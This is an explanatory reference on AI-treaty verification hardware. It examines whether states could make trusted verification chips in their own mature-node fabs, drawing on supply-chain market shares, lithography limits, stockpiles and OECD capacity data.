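# Which States Can Make Mature-Node Chips at Home for Verifying an AI Treaty

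## Why a treaty party would want verification chips from its own fabs

Verification chips would record, check or report what the computers in an AI data centre did, so that one state could confirm that another was keeping to an agreement on AI. Rival powers have not yet agreed to limit AI, and most of the hardware for checking such an agreement exists only as designs. Under any of these designs, a state that used chips from its rival's factory would be relying on its rival, which is what verification is meant to avoid.

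One remedy is for each state to make its own verification chips. This is plausible because a verification chip does not have to be as advanced as the AI processors around it. Quite a few states have factories working at 28 to 180 nanometres, many generations behind those that make AI processors, and these could probably produce many of the parts.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot tell whether others are doing the same, since one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) points out that satellite pictures show roughly how large a data centre is, but the hardware inside could be doing many different things. Outside observation reveals little, so verification requires instruments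 inside the data centre.

Those instruments could be features of the AI chip or separate devices next to it, such as a network tap, which copies the data passing along a cable. Baker and colleagues see an advantage in separate devices because engineers could add some versions to AI chips already in use. Harack and colleagues think separate devices could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside AI chips would take several years to spread.

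Researchers call the party whose data centre is under scrutiny the Prover and the party doing the checking the Verifier. In a treaty with mutual obligations, each state would be both. The verification device sits in the Prover's data centre but serves the Verifier. The Verifier fears that a tampered device will always report good behaviour, while the Prover fears that the device will leak trade secrets, customer data or AI models. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Naci Cankaya makes the worst-case assumption that each party is a government in league with all of its domestic companies. Under that assumption, a supplier's good commercial reputation is no reason to trust its device.

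### The likely parties and where their talks stand

The United States and China are the main parties in every proposal. Cankaya imagines an agreement between them and "other jurisdictions", with rules such as declaring AI models during and after training, running only approved models, and banning certain uses. Europe has data centres to declare and a strong position in chipmaking equipment. Russia has far less AI hardware but decades of experience in arms control with the United States. Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and India might side with the United States, with China, or with neither.

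Official talks are a long way from any of this. In September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The two governments do not even share a name for the dialogue. In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026), the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese State Council calls it the AI Dialogue. Both describe its purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

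Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By the end of the month, neither side had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

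As of early December 2026, there is no announced limit on AI development to verify. A deal between two states would differ from the global regulation that Trump rejected, but neither government has proposed such a deal. Making verification chips at home would therefore be preparation for a possible treaty, which matters mainly because arranging a factory takes much longer than arranging a summit.

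### Wafers, fabs and nodes

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 200 or 300 millimetres across. A fab (fabrication plant) builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer, making hundreds or thousands of copies of a chip on each disc. The chips are then cut apart, put in protective packages and tested, often at another site and often in another country.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Its name is a length in nanometres that once matched a real dimension of the transistor but no longer matches any single feature on the chip. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. The most advanced AI processors are made on nodes with names such as 5 nm or 3 nm. Mature nodes are 28 nm or older, and they produce much of the world's simpler electronics, including chips for cars, power supplies and industrial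 machines.

Companies that own fabs do business in two main ways. A foundry makes chips to other firms' designs; Taiwan's TSMC is the largest. An integrated manufacturer, such as Texas Instruments, makes chips of its own design. A foundry is in business to take orders like a government's for a new verification chip, but an integrated manufacturer may have plenty of suitable machines and no routine way to accept an outsider's design.

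A government might also use an FPGA (field-programmable gate array) instead of ordering a new design. The buyer configures an FPGA's logic after manufacture, so one stock product can become a network tap, a comparison device or something else. American and Chinese companies both sell FPGAs, though they may not fabricate them at home.

### Why inspecting a rival's chip may not be enough

Cankaya's working paper treats any semiconductor device that processes information as untrusted "even if inspected", unless the party relying on it had it fabricated and assembled domestically. Taken literally, the assembly requirement excludes a chip made in a domestic fab but packaged abroad.

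A treaty party would want chips from its own fabs because a buyer can test what a chip does but cannot easily show that it does nothing else. Cankaya cites researchers who planted a sabotage mechanism by changing the distribution of dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. They did this without adding circuitry or altering the layout, and the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. By Cankaya's account, specialists have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have failed at anything beyond extremely simple custom chips. One review he quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

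Harack and colleagues reach a similar view of advanced chips for different reasons. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors spread across dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to image them all without destroying the chip. No one can prove that two chips are identical either, so a state that took dozens of samples apart still couldn't be sure about the ones it installed.

They are more hopeful about older chips. They write that investigators can reliably image single-layer semiconductors at much larger node sizes, and call for research into where the limit lies. Their example is a study of Intel's Pentium processor, a 1990s design made on a process coarser than 180 nm, so the study is weak evidence of what an inspector could do at 28 nm. Such imaging would also be better at finding extra circuitry than altered dopants.

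Cankaya's rule is best read as a cautious planning assumption. He presents it as an assertion based on his own research and conversations with security experts, and he invites readers to dispute it. Negotiators might accept less than the rule requires. A home fab also does not make a chip secure by itself. Cankaya says that hardening a supply chain for one country's security agencies takes years and expensive infrastructure.

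### Checking one side's chips against the other's

If neither side trusts the other's chip, both can install their own and compare the results. Cankaya's design works this way, and its details show which chips a state would need.

The Verifier's network taps sit on the links that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. Each tap computes a hash of each batch of traffic. A hash is a short string that changes if even one bit of the traffic changes, but it does not reveal the content. Only hashes leave the building. On the way out, each hash passes through an optical splitter, which is little more than fused glass fibre and copies the light signal. The Prover takes one copy and checks that it matches the hash it computes from its own record of the traffic. If it does, the Prover knows that the tap sent out only a hash.

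A hostile tap could still hide a message in the timing or exact colour of the light. To block this, the Prover's equipment converts the signal to electricity and back to light before passing it on. The Prover could alter the Verifier's message during this step, so a second splitter returns a copy of the converted signal to the Verifier's device, which compares it with what it sent.

Later the Verifier picks some of the hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The Prover delivers it to a sealed auditing room inside its own facility, where at least three small computer systems repeat the work. The Prover trusts one system, the Verifier another, and a third party another. The systems share as little hardware, software and supply chain as possible. If their verdicts agree, a minimal result leaves the room; otherwise nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

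Checking a random sample of workloads keeps auditing affordable. If a fraction *p* of the workloads break the rules and the Verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 300 random checks find no violations, the Verifier can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of workloads break the rules, however large the data centre is. Cankaya thinks the auditing room might hold as few as three server racks.

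Repeating an AI calculation takes powerful processors, which few states can make. Cankaya gets around this by dividing the work. An ordinary, untrusted AI accelerator does the heavy calculation without receiving the Prover's claimed answer. A small trusted device sends it the inputs and compares the result with the claim, so the trusted part can stay very simple. Cankaya cites TrustGuard as a precedent, an earlier project that put a trusted device of this general type on an FPGA with 3,543 lines of hardware code.

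### A pair of chips on every device

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, April 2025) discusses a proposed technology in which a security processor accompanies each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, and makes verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done or will do. If two blocs cannot agree on a single security processor, everything would pass through two, and each bloc would design and manufacture one of them to a shared specification. In the paper's sketch of this design, the device locks itself if the two outputs differ.

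A fault in either chip could stop an expensive AI processor, which is a harsher consequence than an investigation. Each bloc would therefore depend on the quality of the other's manufacturing even while distrusting its motives. The design also still requires some shared trust, because both blocs must believe that nobody has tampered with the component that compares the chips' outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting that component with several nested enclosures from different blocs.

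They see the approach as most workable with two blocs. A country outside both could rely on the result as long as it believed the two would not collude. They suggest that an increase in security overhead from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost would not necessarily make the approach unworkable.

Harack and colleagues also suggest that two or more independently designed systems could each record the same network traffic, with another from a neutral party to raise the alarm if the records disagree. The agreement among these proposals is some evidence in their favor, but the field is small. Aarne and Aaron Scher of MIRI both co-wrote the Harack report, and Cankaya thanks Scher for comments on his draft.

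### Sharing one fab instead

Rivals could also build the chips together in a fab that each side monitors. Aarne and Petrie describe one with cameras, resident observers from each bloc, and machines that can produce only the agreed design. Inspectors would send perhaps one finished device in a thousand for exhaustive testing. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 bad devices into production, the sampling alone would have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

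That is useful against bulk tampering. But by the same arithmetic, inspectors would have about a 1% chance of checking any of ten bad devices, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that stealing a powerful AI model might require compromising only one device. Other safeguards would have to catch such small-scale tampering.

Harack and colleagues leave open how far states could get, if every other effort failed, by cooperating on open-source chip designs and making them only on older, "trailing-node" equipment. Simpler chips are easier to examine after they are made, and older factories hold fewer of the trade secrets that would make TSMC, or its government, refuse to let inspectors in. Nobody has answered this question, and it concerns joint production rather than each state making its own chips. If states could get far enough this way, the case for home fabs would be weaker, because one closely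 watched factory could serve everyone. A shared fab would still fail Cankaya's rule, however, because it would be on foreign soil for at least one of its users.

### Could the parties just buy the parts?

Cankaya himself poses the most direct challenge to home fabrication. He says his system needs no newly designed technology and that engineers could in principle build it from off-the-shelf components. He wants deployment to take weeks or months, using existing supply chains. He also recommends that the field "strongly de-prioritizes" the search for general-purpose processors or AI accelerators that two rival states could both trust. A government that read only these points might conclude that it had no reason to involve a fab.

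But he advises against seeking *mutual* trust. He still requires each side to have processors that it trusts itself, and his own rule determines where those must come from. A Chinese inspector could buy an American FPGA off the shelf but would not trust it. The two positions are consistent only if each party buys off-the-shelf chips made in its own country, at least for the few chips on which its security depends.

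Some of those chips may not be available off the shelf. Cankaya says the small trusted devices in the auditing room "may need to be custom FPGAs". His design also calls for an active warden, a device that strips hidden signals out of network traffic. The most advanced one he knows of runs on a reprogrammed commercial switch. A treaty would probably need a purpose-made FPGA instead, and nobody has yet built a warden into FPGA logic. He says research has mostly solved hashing traffic at full speed, but he is not aware of a commercial product that does it. Harack and colleagues are even more doubtful about off-the-shelf hardware and expect that central components may need to be designed for the purpose.

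The table sorts the main parts of Cankaya's system by who has to trust them. The last column applies his rule strictly.

| Part | Who must trust it | Need for a home fab |
|---|---|---|
| Optical splitters and one-way links | Both sides | None: they contain no digital logic, and both sides can inspect them |
| Network taps that compute hashes | Verifier | Yes, the Verifier's |
| Equipment that rechecks hashes and cleans outgoing signals | Prover | Yes, the Prover's |
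| Small comparison devices in the auditing room | Each side trusts its own | Yes, one source for each side |
| AI accelerators that repeat calculations | Nobody | None |
| The third party's system in the auditing room | Third party | Yes, outside both rivals' supply chains |

Home fabs are left with a short list of fairly simple digital chips to make, which is encouraging for a state whose factories stop at 28 nm or even 90 nm. States outside the American and Chinese supply chains also have a reason to care about their own fabs, even if they have little AI to declare, because they could be the third party in the auditing room.

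A state limited to mature nodes might not be able to make every part it needs. A tap on an optical cable needs a signal processor to turn light into bits, and Cankaya calls such processors sophisticated and slow to harden against sabotage. Those for the fastest data-centre links are normally made at nodes well below 28 nm. The state might therefore have to tap slower links, spread the traffic over more devices, or accept a foreign component at the point where evidence enters the system.

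Even for simple chips, a home fab may not give a state full control over its supply. The fab can belong to a foreign company, run on imported chemicals, and depend on machines the state cannot build, and each of these gives outsiders some control over the supply.

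## What making a chip without foreign help requires

Making a chip often takes more than 1,000 steps, with 70 or more border crossings before the chip reaches a customer, according to *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a survey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A verification chip would be much simpler than an AI processor, but it would pass through the same stages, and a fab normally relies on something from abroad at nearly every stage.

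The survey's market shares are mostly for 2019. They also count a company under the country of its headquarters, even if it produces elsewhere, so they are better evidence of whom a state depends on than of which factories are on its territory.

### From design files to masks

To design a chip, engineers specify what it should do, write out its logic, turn the logic into a physical layout of transistors and wires, and check that the layout will work as intended. This requires electronic design automation (EDA) software, and American companies had 96% of that market. Designers also license ready-made blocks, such as processor cores, so they don't have to design everything themselves. American companies had 52% of that business and European companies 43%. The largest supplier was the British firm Arm.

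A state making a simple chip may be able to avoid both dependencies. RISC-V, an open standard for processors, would let it do without licensed cores. Khan and colleagues also mention American defence research programmes to develop open-source EDA tools that could handle a complete design for some applications. A treaty party might prefer such tools anyway, because it could inspect their code, and foreign software could in principle add unwanted logic to a design before the files reached the fab.

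The finished layout goes to a mask shop, which makes a set of photomasks, transparent plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. Large chipmakers often have their own mask shops, which held 65% of the market in 2017. Other fabs order from specialist companies, mainly in Japan, the United States and Taiwan. The electron-beam and laser machines that write the masks come only from Japan, Germany, the United States and Sweden.

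Each mask set works for only one design, so a state cannot stockpile masks for a chip it has not yet designed. A foreign mask shop would also receive the chip's full layout and might be able to alter it. A maker of car electronics can usually accept that risk, but a treaty party probably could not.

### Building up the layers

The fab starts with blank wafers. Japanese companies supplied 56% of them, followed by companies from Taiwan (16%), Europe (14%) and South Korea (10%). No major wafer producer is headquartered in the United States, although some foreign firms make wafers there.

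The fab then repeats a cycle for each layer of the chip, possibly dozens of times. A deposition tool covers the wafer with a thin film. Another machine spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, on top. A lithography machine shines light through the mask, and a developer dissolves the exposed resist, leaving openings in the shape of the pattern. An etching tool then cuts through the openings into the film below, or an ion implanter fires dopants through them into the silicon. Finally, the fab strips off the remaining resist, cleans the wafer and polishes it flat for the next layer. Inspection tools check for errors throughout.

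According to *Nanomodular Electronics* (Filler and Reinhardt, 2023), making a chip takes up to 1,400 steps in one unbroken process, and a single failed step can turn the wafer into scrap. A fab that lacks a machine or chemical therefore cannot simply skip the steps that need it.

Few countries make the machines. The table gives CSET's market shares for 2024, except in the last row, which gives information for 2019 from Khan and colleagues.

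| Machine | Main supplier countries |
|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% |
| Deposition | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% |
| Dry etching | United States 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% |
| Polishing | United States 60%; Japanese and Chinese firms also sell these tools |
| Ion implantation | United States dominant; Japan and Taiwan supply most of the rest |

The cycle also uses up materials. Japanese firms held about 90% of the photoresist market, and a fab cannot easily switch resists, because each suits one kind of lithography. China was weak in this area in 2019, but *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (Ma, 2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers see "significant progress" in domestic production. German, American and French companies lead in specialised gases, and American, German and Japanese companies in the liquid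 chemicals for etching and cleaning.

For raw materials, however, other states often depend on China. China produced 64% of the world's silicon, 84% of its tungsten and 96% of its low-grade gallium. A state with excellent chemical companies may still need Chinese ores and metals to supply them.

### Testing and packaging

The last stage, in which workers cut up the wafer, then package and test the chips, is the easiest to set up at home. Khan and colleagues describe it as labour-intensive, with the lowest barriers to entry in the supply chain. Companies from Taiwan had 29% of the business, American companies 28%, Chinese companies 14% and South Korean companies 13%. The American figure probably overstates how much packaging happens in the United States, since it includes work that American companies do abroad.

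Test equipment is harder to replace. Japanese and American companies supply most of the testers for complex digital chips, and China's share in 2024 was 5%. China leads in testers for simpler components, with 69% of the market, but a verification chip would need the digital kind.

### Four tests for a home fab

No official standard says when a state can make chips without foreign help, so this reference uses four tests of its own.

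| Test | What a state needs in order to pass | How a fab can pass and still fail the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A working fab on its own soil, at the right node | A foreign company owns the fab and can turn down the order |
| Ownership | Control of the fab by the state or a domestic company | The fab runs on imported resist and wafers |
| Supply | The ability to keep the fab running if imports stopped | The machines are foreign, and nobody at home could replace them |
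| Tool | A domestic industry that could build the machines | |

How soon a state would be unable to make chips depends on which test it fails. A state without a fab on its soil could not make them from the outset. If the fab is foreign-owned, the owner or its government could refuse an order within days. Ownership can also lead to open conflict, as it did at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent. The host government could seize the fab, but it might lose the engineers, process recipes and software needed to run it. A fab that failed only the supply test would run until its stocks ran out. One that failed only the tool test might run for years, until it could no longer repair its machines.

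Perhaps no state passes the tool test when it is strictly applied. The United States leads in most of the machines in the table above but has no supplier of the 193 nm lithography machines that many mature nodes require. The Netherlands has such a supplier but depends on other countries for etching machines. Japan probably comes closest, since its companies sell every type of machine in the table, but Khan and colleagues list only American and Taiwanese makers of the electrochemical tools that deposit copper wiring.

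Partial independence from foreign tools is still useful. TrendForce (2026) reports analysts' estimates that domestic tools account for roughly 20% to 30% of China's equipment use, up from about 10% three years earlier. CSET warns against inferring capability from market share, which is a lagging indicator and leaves out machines that a conglomerate builds only for itself. A state could in principle build a machine too slow and expensive for any commercial fab to buy and still make enough verification chips with it.

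The US chip industry's trade association, SIA (2021), told the government that replicating the global supply chain would be "unrealistically expensive and unproductive" for any country. CSIS's *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain* concludes that no country can currently perform every role in the supply chain for all the types of chip a modern economy needs. Both are probably right, but a treaty party would need only a few types of fairly simple chip, and it could accept a cost per chip that would bankrupt a commercial producer.

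The tests measure whether a state could get its chips, not whether those chips would be free of tampering. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) considers attacks at every stage from design through manufacturing and concludes that no single countermeasure offers enough protection. A hostile helium supplier could cut off the supply but could not insert a hidden circuit into the chips, whereas a hostile supplier of design software, masks or packaging would have a real opportunity to tamper with them. A state with limited money might do well to develop domestic sources of those three first, even if it still imported wafers and gases.

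### Why the node matters

The node largely determines which lithography machine a fab needs. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates this market, gives a formula for the smallest feature that a machine can print:

CD = k1 × wavelength / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of the feature. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. The factor k1 accounts for the rest of the process, including the resist, the mask and the angle of the illumination. Lowering k1 allows smaller features but leaves less room for error.

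In a single exposure, k1 cannot go below 0.25. Parallel lines on a mask split the light into separate beams, and finer lines widen the angle between the beams. The lens has to collect at least two beams to form an image of the lines, so the pattern disappears once the angle is too wide for that.

Three cases cover most of the range from 180 to 28 nm:

| Machine | Calculation | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|
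| 248 nm light | 0.4 × 248 / 0.8 | 124 nm |
| 193 nm light, dry | 0.31 × 193 / 0.93 | 64 nm |
| 193 nm light, immersion | 0.28 × 193 / 1.35 | 40 nm |

These values of k1 are realistic. ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:860N*, a 248 nm machine with an NA of up to 0.80, can print 110 nm features, which implies a k1 of about 0.35. ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:1460K*, a dry 193 nm machine with an NA of 0.93, has a rated resolution of 65 nm. ASML's immersion machines reach 38 nm at an NA of 1.35, according to *ASML Veldhoven* in the supplier directory Environmental Expert.

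The last two cases use the same wavelength of light. In air, NA cannot exceed 1. Immersion lithography puts a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets light reach the resist at angles that would otherwise be impossible. Raising NA from 0.93 to 1.35 shrinks the smallest feature by about 31%, and a slightly lower k1 accounts for the rest of the reduction. ASML developed its immersion system in 2003, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*.

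The results in the table are half-pitches, which are different from node names. In a pattern of equal lines and gaps, the half-pitch is the width of one line. On a typical 28 nm process, the tightest wiring has a half-pitch of around 45 nm. An immersion machine that prints 40 nm can therefore make "28 nm" chips in one exposure per layer, while a dry machine that prints 64 nm cannot.

The next table matches each node to the light its finest layers normally need. It draws on Khan and colleagues and on the OECD's *The chip landscape*, which says nodes of 40 nm and smaller depend on immersion. The last column lists only established suppliers of mass-production machines and leaves out Chinese and Russian projects.

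| Node | Lithography for the finest layers | Established suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 248 nm | ASML, Canon, Nikon |
| 130 nm | 248 nm, sometimes dry 193 nm | ASML, Canon, Nikon |
| 90 nm | Dry 193 nm | ASML, Nikon |
| 65 nm | Dry 193 nm | ASML, Nikon |
| 40 nm | Immersion 193 nm | ASML, Nikon |
| 28 nm | Immersion 193 nm | ASML, Nikon |

The boundaries are not exact. Khan and colleagues set the limit for 248 nm light at the 150 nm node, but ASML's specifications suggest that it can reach 130 nm. Engineers can also get past the limit of a dry machine by splitting a layer between two masks and printing it in two passes. This adds steps and requires the two patterns to line up almost perfectly, so in practice fabs use immersion.

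A fab at a newer node still needs the older machines. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:1060K*, a 248 nm machine is ideal for some wiring and implant layers at nodes from 20 to 29 nm. A 28 nm fab typically runs several types of lithography machine and needs the right resist for each.

Moving from 65 to 40 nm probably reduces a state's independence more than any other step. It requires immersion machines, immersion resists and specialised equipment to coat and develop those resists. Japan was the key producer of this equipment in 2019. In practice, the step also requires 300 mm wafers, which accounted for 99.7% of world capacity at 45 nm and below. Fewer companies can make these than 200 mm wafers.

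Chips at the 180 nm node are comparatively easy to make. Filler and Reinhardt call it one of the last nodes at which engineers could print the smallest features without optical "tricks", such as distorting the shapes on the mask to compensate for blurring. They estimate that a new 180 nm fab costs about $100 million, compared with about $10 billion for a 5 nm fab. These figures are rough, but they suggest that many governments could afford their own small fab if an old node were good enough.

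A state could make small numbers of chips without a lithography scanner. Electron-beam machines can draw a pattern directly on the wafer, with no mask, and they match the resolution of advanced scanners. They are far too slow for mass production, but about 4% of their sales in 2019 were for making chips in small volumes. A treaty party might use one for its most sensitive devices, but the main suppliers were German and Japanese, so most states would still depend on an imported machine.

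### How long could a fab run without imports?

Companies have little reason to reveal how many weeks of photoresist, wafers or spare parts they hold, so public figures are scarce. The number would also vary by item. Blank wafers keep well in sealed containers. Photoresist ages, usually over months, so a fab has to keep replacing it. Spare parts are hard to plan for because nobody knows which part will fail next.

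Helium is better documented because of the war with Iran. Fabs use it to cool chips during manufacturing, and it has no affordable substitute. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off helium from Qatar, which had produced about 30% of the world's supply. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (November 2026) quoted Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, who had not heard of any company shutting a plant over the shortage. The South Korean memory maker SK Hynix had said earlier that year that its stocks and varied suppliers left "almost no chance" of an effect. Polar Semiconductor, which has a fab in Minnesota, had three suppliers, one of which had restricted deliveries.

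Taiwan looked more vulnerable because its chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). By July, however, the United States had become the largest supplier of helium and similar gases to each of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026). Supplies had also become scarcer and more expensive, and Japan's largest industrial gas company announced price rises averaging more than 30% (DIGITIMES, *China moves to build helium reserve*, 2026).

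This is good evidence that fabs can survive losing one large source of a material. It is much weaker evidence that they could survive an embargo, because other producers were still willing to sell, though China, itself a heavy importer, temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July (Hsiao 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). A treaty party that fell out with the United States and its allies could lose resist, wafers, spare parts and repair engineers all at once, and the helium shortage does not show how long a fab would last then.

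A state could make its stockpile of materials last much longer by reserving it for verification chips instead of keeping the whole fab busy. A better option would be to make all the chips it expected to need, with plenty of spares, while trade was still open, since finished chips take up little space and need no helium. However, engineers would have to settle the design early, and if a flaw came to light during an embargo, the state would need its stocks of resist and wafers to make replacements.

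### Old machines and spare parts

Mature-node machines last for decades, so the tool test is less urgent than it seems. A state that cannot build lithography machines can still buy new ones, or buy used ones to add capacity, replace a broken machine or supply spare parts for others of the same model. ASML still markets a machine that uses 248 nm light and accepts 200 mm wafers. ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:400L* describes a newer mercury-lamp model that also accepts 200 mm wafers and prints features down to 220 nm.

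States can't depend on the second-hand market, though. Filler and Reinhardt write that almost all machines for older nodes are still in use, so few come up for sale and those that do are expensive. Foreign governments can also use export controls to block sales and servicing. The safest time to buy is before a dispute begins. China accumulated chipmaking equipment on a large scale over the three years to early 2025, according to DIGITIMES. Even a large stock of machines wears out, and it is of limited use unless technicians can maintain it without the manufacturer's help.

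### Memory, design kits and packaging

Not every fab at a suitable node could make a suitable chip. Many verification devices would need non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. This memory could store the device's software and the secret cryptographic keys that prove its identity. Its contents are harder for an attacker to read or replace if the memory is on the main chip than if it is on a separate chip on the circuit board. Many FPGAs are more exposed for this reason, because they load their configuration from a separate memory chip every time they start.

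Putting such memory on a logic chip takes extra manufacturing steps that many fabs do not offer. The OECD counts 244 fabs that can make mature logic and 72 that can make specialty memory, the category that includes embedded memory. Even if all 72 could also make mature logic, they would be less than a third of the logic fabs. The figure of 72 is only a rough guide, because the data are incomplete and the category also includes stand-alone memory chips. A smaller node is no advantage. The OECD identifies the range from 45 nm to just under 90 nm as important for embedded memory, and conventional flash memory becomes harder to build into logic chips at around 28 nm.

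Outside engineers would also need the fab's process design kit, a set of files with the rules for laying out a chip on that process, models of how its transistors behave, and usually a library of ready-made circuits. Without the kit, they cannot produce a layout that the fab will accept. Foundries routinely prepare kits for their customers. An integrated manufacturer may have one only for its own staff, in a form that outsiders would struggle to use, so a government that wanted access might have to pay for months of preparation.

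Packaging would have to be secure as well as domestic. A packaging plant handles each chip individually, so someone there could swap a genuine chip for a copy. Testing often takes place at the same site, and workers may also load the secret keys there, so an intruder could steal the keys without altering the circuitry. Cankaya's rule requiring domestic assembly therefore makes sense. A state with a good fab but no packaging plant would have to build at least a small, guarded one. That should be among the cheaper gaps to fill, especially if the plant handled only verification chips.

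## How much capacity each state has and how much a treaty would use

Most states with a suitable fab have far more capacity than a treaty would need. On the assumptions set out below, making ten million small verification chips would use about 3% of an average fab's annual capacity. Published capacity figures need care because different organisations give very different numbers for the same country, and a large total can include fabs that are unsuitable for making these chips.

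### The OECD's count

The OECD keeps a database of 1,433 fabs, of which 1,326 were producing chips in September 2025. It measures capacity in wafer starts per month (WSPM), the maximum number of wafers that a fab can process in a month. Fabs use wafers of different sizes, so the figures are in 200 mm (8-inch) equivalents. A 300 mm wafer counts as 2.25 wafers because it has 2.25 times the area. WSPM does not measure how many chips fit on a wafer or how many of them work.

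The most relevant category for verification chips is mature logic, which the OECD defines as logic chips at 20 nm or older. This is slightly broader than the 28 nm limit used here and has no upper limit on node size, so it includes some fabs that cannot make even 180 nm chips.

| Location | Mature logic in production (million WSPM) | Planned or under construction (million WSPM) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 4.23 | 0.81 |
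| Taiwan | 2.48 | None found |
| Japan | 1.24 | 0.18 |
| United States | About 0.8 | None found |
| Germany | Not stated | 0.09 |
| South Korea | Not stated | None found |

The American figure, 0.8 million, is the least reliable in the table because it is an approximate reading of a chart in Pranay Kotasthane's summary of the OECD paper. The paper's text gives no American figure, but it ranks the United States fourth, ahead of Singapore, which fits the reading. Europe is harder to place because the OECD puts the European Union's capacity for chips of every kind at about 2 million WSPM but does not say how much of that is mature logic.

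China's planned additions are three times those of Japan and Germany together. TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (2026) similarly finds that Chinese foundries account for nearly 70% of the growth in 300 mm mature-node capacity. The two organisations count different things, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that most new mature capacity will be in China.

The United States is building many fabs, but for products other than mature logic chips. Its planned additions include 1.71 million WSPM for commodity memory, 0.64 million for analog chips and 0.62 million for advanced logic, according to the OECD. The OECD also notes that a fab optimised for analog chips cannot make logic chips, so these additions would do little for a state that needed mature logic.

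Any of these plans could change. Construction of a "planned" fab might start next quarter or in five years. The OECD also gives examples of fabs that once looked likely to open but have since stalled, including an ams-OSRAM project in Malaysia that the company began building in 2022 and scaled back in 2024.

### What the totals hide

The OECD counts each fab where it is located, regardless of who owns it, so its figures are useful for the location test but not very useful for the ownership test. In the five largest producers (China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States), domestic companies own most of the capacity, so counting by owner would change the figures only modestly. In Singapore, Malaysia, Austria and Ireland, foreign companies built most of the capacity. Singapore has the fifth-largest mature-logic capacity but might control very little of it in a dispute.

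Assigning a company to a country can be hard. STMicroelectronics is incorporated in the Netherlands, has its legal headquarters in Switzerland, and runs fabs in Singapore, France and Italy. Most commercial databases list it as Swiss or Italian.

Adding the categories together greatly overstates total capacity. Many fabs can make several types of chip, and the OECD counts a fab's whole capacity under each type. A fab with a capacity of 40,000 WSPM that can make both analog chips and specialty memory adds 40,000 to each category, and so 80,000 to the sum. China's six categories add up to 17.8 million WSPM, but its total capacity is about 12 to 13 million on Kotasthane's reading of the OECD charts.

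Capacity figures are especially likely to overstate mature logic, because only about a quarter of the 244 fabs that can make it make nothing else. China's 4.23 million WSPM is the capacity of all the Chinese fabs that *could* make mature logic, many of which are making power or analog chips at any given time. The database does not show how a fab divides its wafers between products, so nobody can correct the figure from public data. The OECD also left out 375 fabs that it could not assign to any category, which understates capacity.

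This double counting matters less for a treaty than for a study of the chip market. A government that needs verification chips wants to know which fabs could make them, and it could pay one of them to switch. But the double counting does mean that the capacity can't be treated as idle.

The totals also mix foundries with integrated manufacturers, which may have no way to accept an outside design. The OECD has checked the business models of the 50 largest companies, which hold 82% of world capacity. Among the economies it compares, only China and Taiwan have more than half of their capacity in foundries. Integrated manufacturers dominate in Japan, and they would hold more than half of American capacity even if all the planned fabs opened. Japan's total of 1.24 million WSPM is half of Taiwan's 2.48 million, but its capacity open to outside designs may be less than half of Taiwan's.

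Breaking the figures down by node would help, but the data are poor. SEMI, the industry association that supplies most of them, lists only one feature size for each fab, often the smallest it can make. TechInsights, the other main supplier, may list the same fab at 40, 65, 90 and 130 nm. The OECD concludes that the data tend to overstate capacity at a fab's smallest node. A state's capacity at 90 or 130 nm, which might be good enough for a verification chip, can be missing from the data.

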